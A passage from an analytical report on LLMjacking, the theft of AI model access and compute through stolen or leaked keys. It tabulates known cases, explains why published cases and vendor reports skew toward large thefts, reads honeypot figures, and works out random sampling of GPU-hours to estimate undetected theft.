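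| FortiGuard case, undated | Leaked administrator key | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Log of model requests |
| AI gateway, June 2026 | Unconfirmed, possibly a guessed password | Not stated | Connections to a mining pool | Not stated | Logins and started programs |
| Resale service, 2026 | Stolen API keys | Over 500,000 calls, nearly $1 million | Unclear | Unclear, but the calls took under eight hours | Live cost total for each key |
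| Symantec's agent, summer 2026 | Open decoy server | None | The decoy's own log | Not applicable | Request logs from real servers |

The most important detail missing from these cases is how long the misuse took to discover. Without it, nobody can tell from them whether a daily check would have been quick enough or an alert within minutes was necessary.

### Why published cases are a biased sample

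A theft appears in a table like this only if someone notices it and agrees to publish it. Large, sudden thefts are more likely to meet both conditions. Suppose there are 20 large thefts and 80 small ones in a year. If victims notice 80% of the large thefts but only 5% of the small ones, they will notice 16 large thefts and 4 small ones.

| | Large | Small |
|---|---|---|
| All thefts | 20 | 80 |
| Noticed thefts | 16 | 4 |

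Google's researchers contrast the sudden charges of LLMjacking with the gradual drain of mining. That is plausible, since a resale service can use tokens very quickly. But slow LLMjacking is also less likely to reach an investigator, so the known cases may overrepresent large thefts. For example, large thefts could make up 80% of known cases but only 20% of all cases.

Sysdig could study how thieves used stolen models only when they hadn't avoided or disabled logging, so the thieves whose methods researchers know best may be unusually careless. About 95% of the prompts Sysdig examined involved role play, but thieves who checked the logs first may have wanted something quite different.

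Most of the reports come from companies that sell security products. Brucato and Clark recommend Sysdig's detection rules, and Darktrace credits its own products with the discovery. Nuth, Tenable's head of product marketing for cloud security, retells Sysdig's case with a table of what Tenable's product would have detected at each step. The details of an intrusion can still be accurate, but a vendor has little reason to publish a case that its product missed or that could have been solved with a free log.

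Decoys avoid some of this bias because they record every visitor, but their totals are easy to misread. Techzine reports 35,000 "attack sessions" on decoys between December 2025 and January 2026, but these were attempts in which no victim lost money. Lenhard (2026), in *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network*, counted 426,832 requests from 11,312 addresses in four weeks. Only about 6% of the addresses, or roughly 680, sent any request for a model to generate something. Most requests were only checks of which models or software versions were available.

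A site can estimate its rate of theft by checking a random sample of its use, including work that raised no alert. Suppose a thief is taking 384 of the example cluster's 24,576 GPU-hours a day. If staff picked 300 GPU-hours at random over a month and asked who needed each one, they would have about a 99% chance of picking at least one stolen hour. Many of the hours would belong to the same large jobs, so staff would need to ask far fewer than 300 questions.
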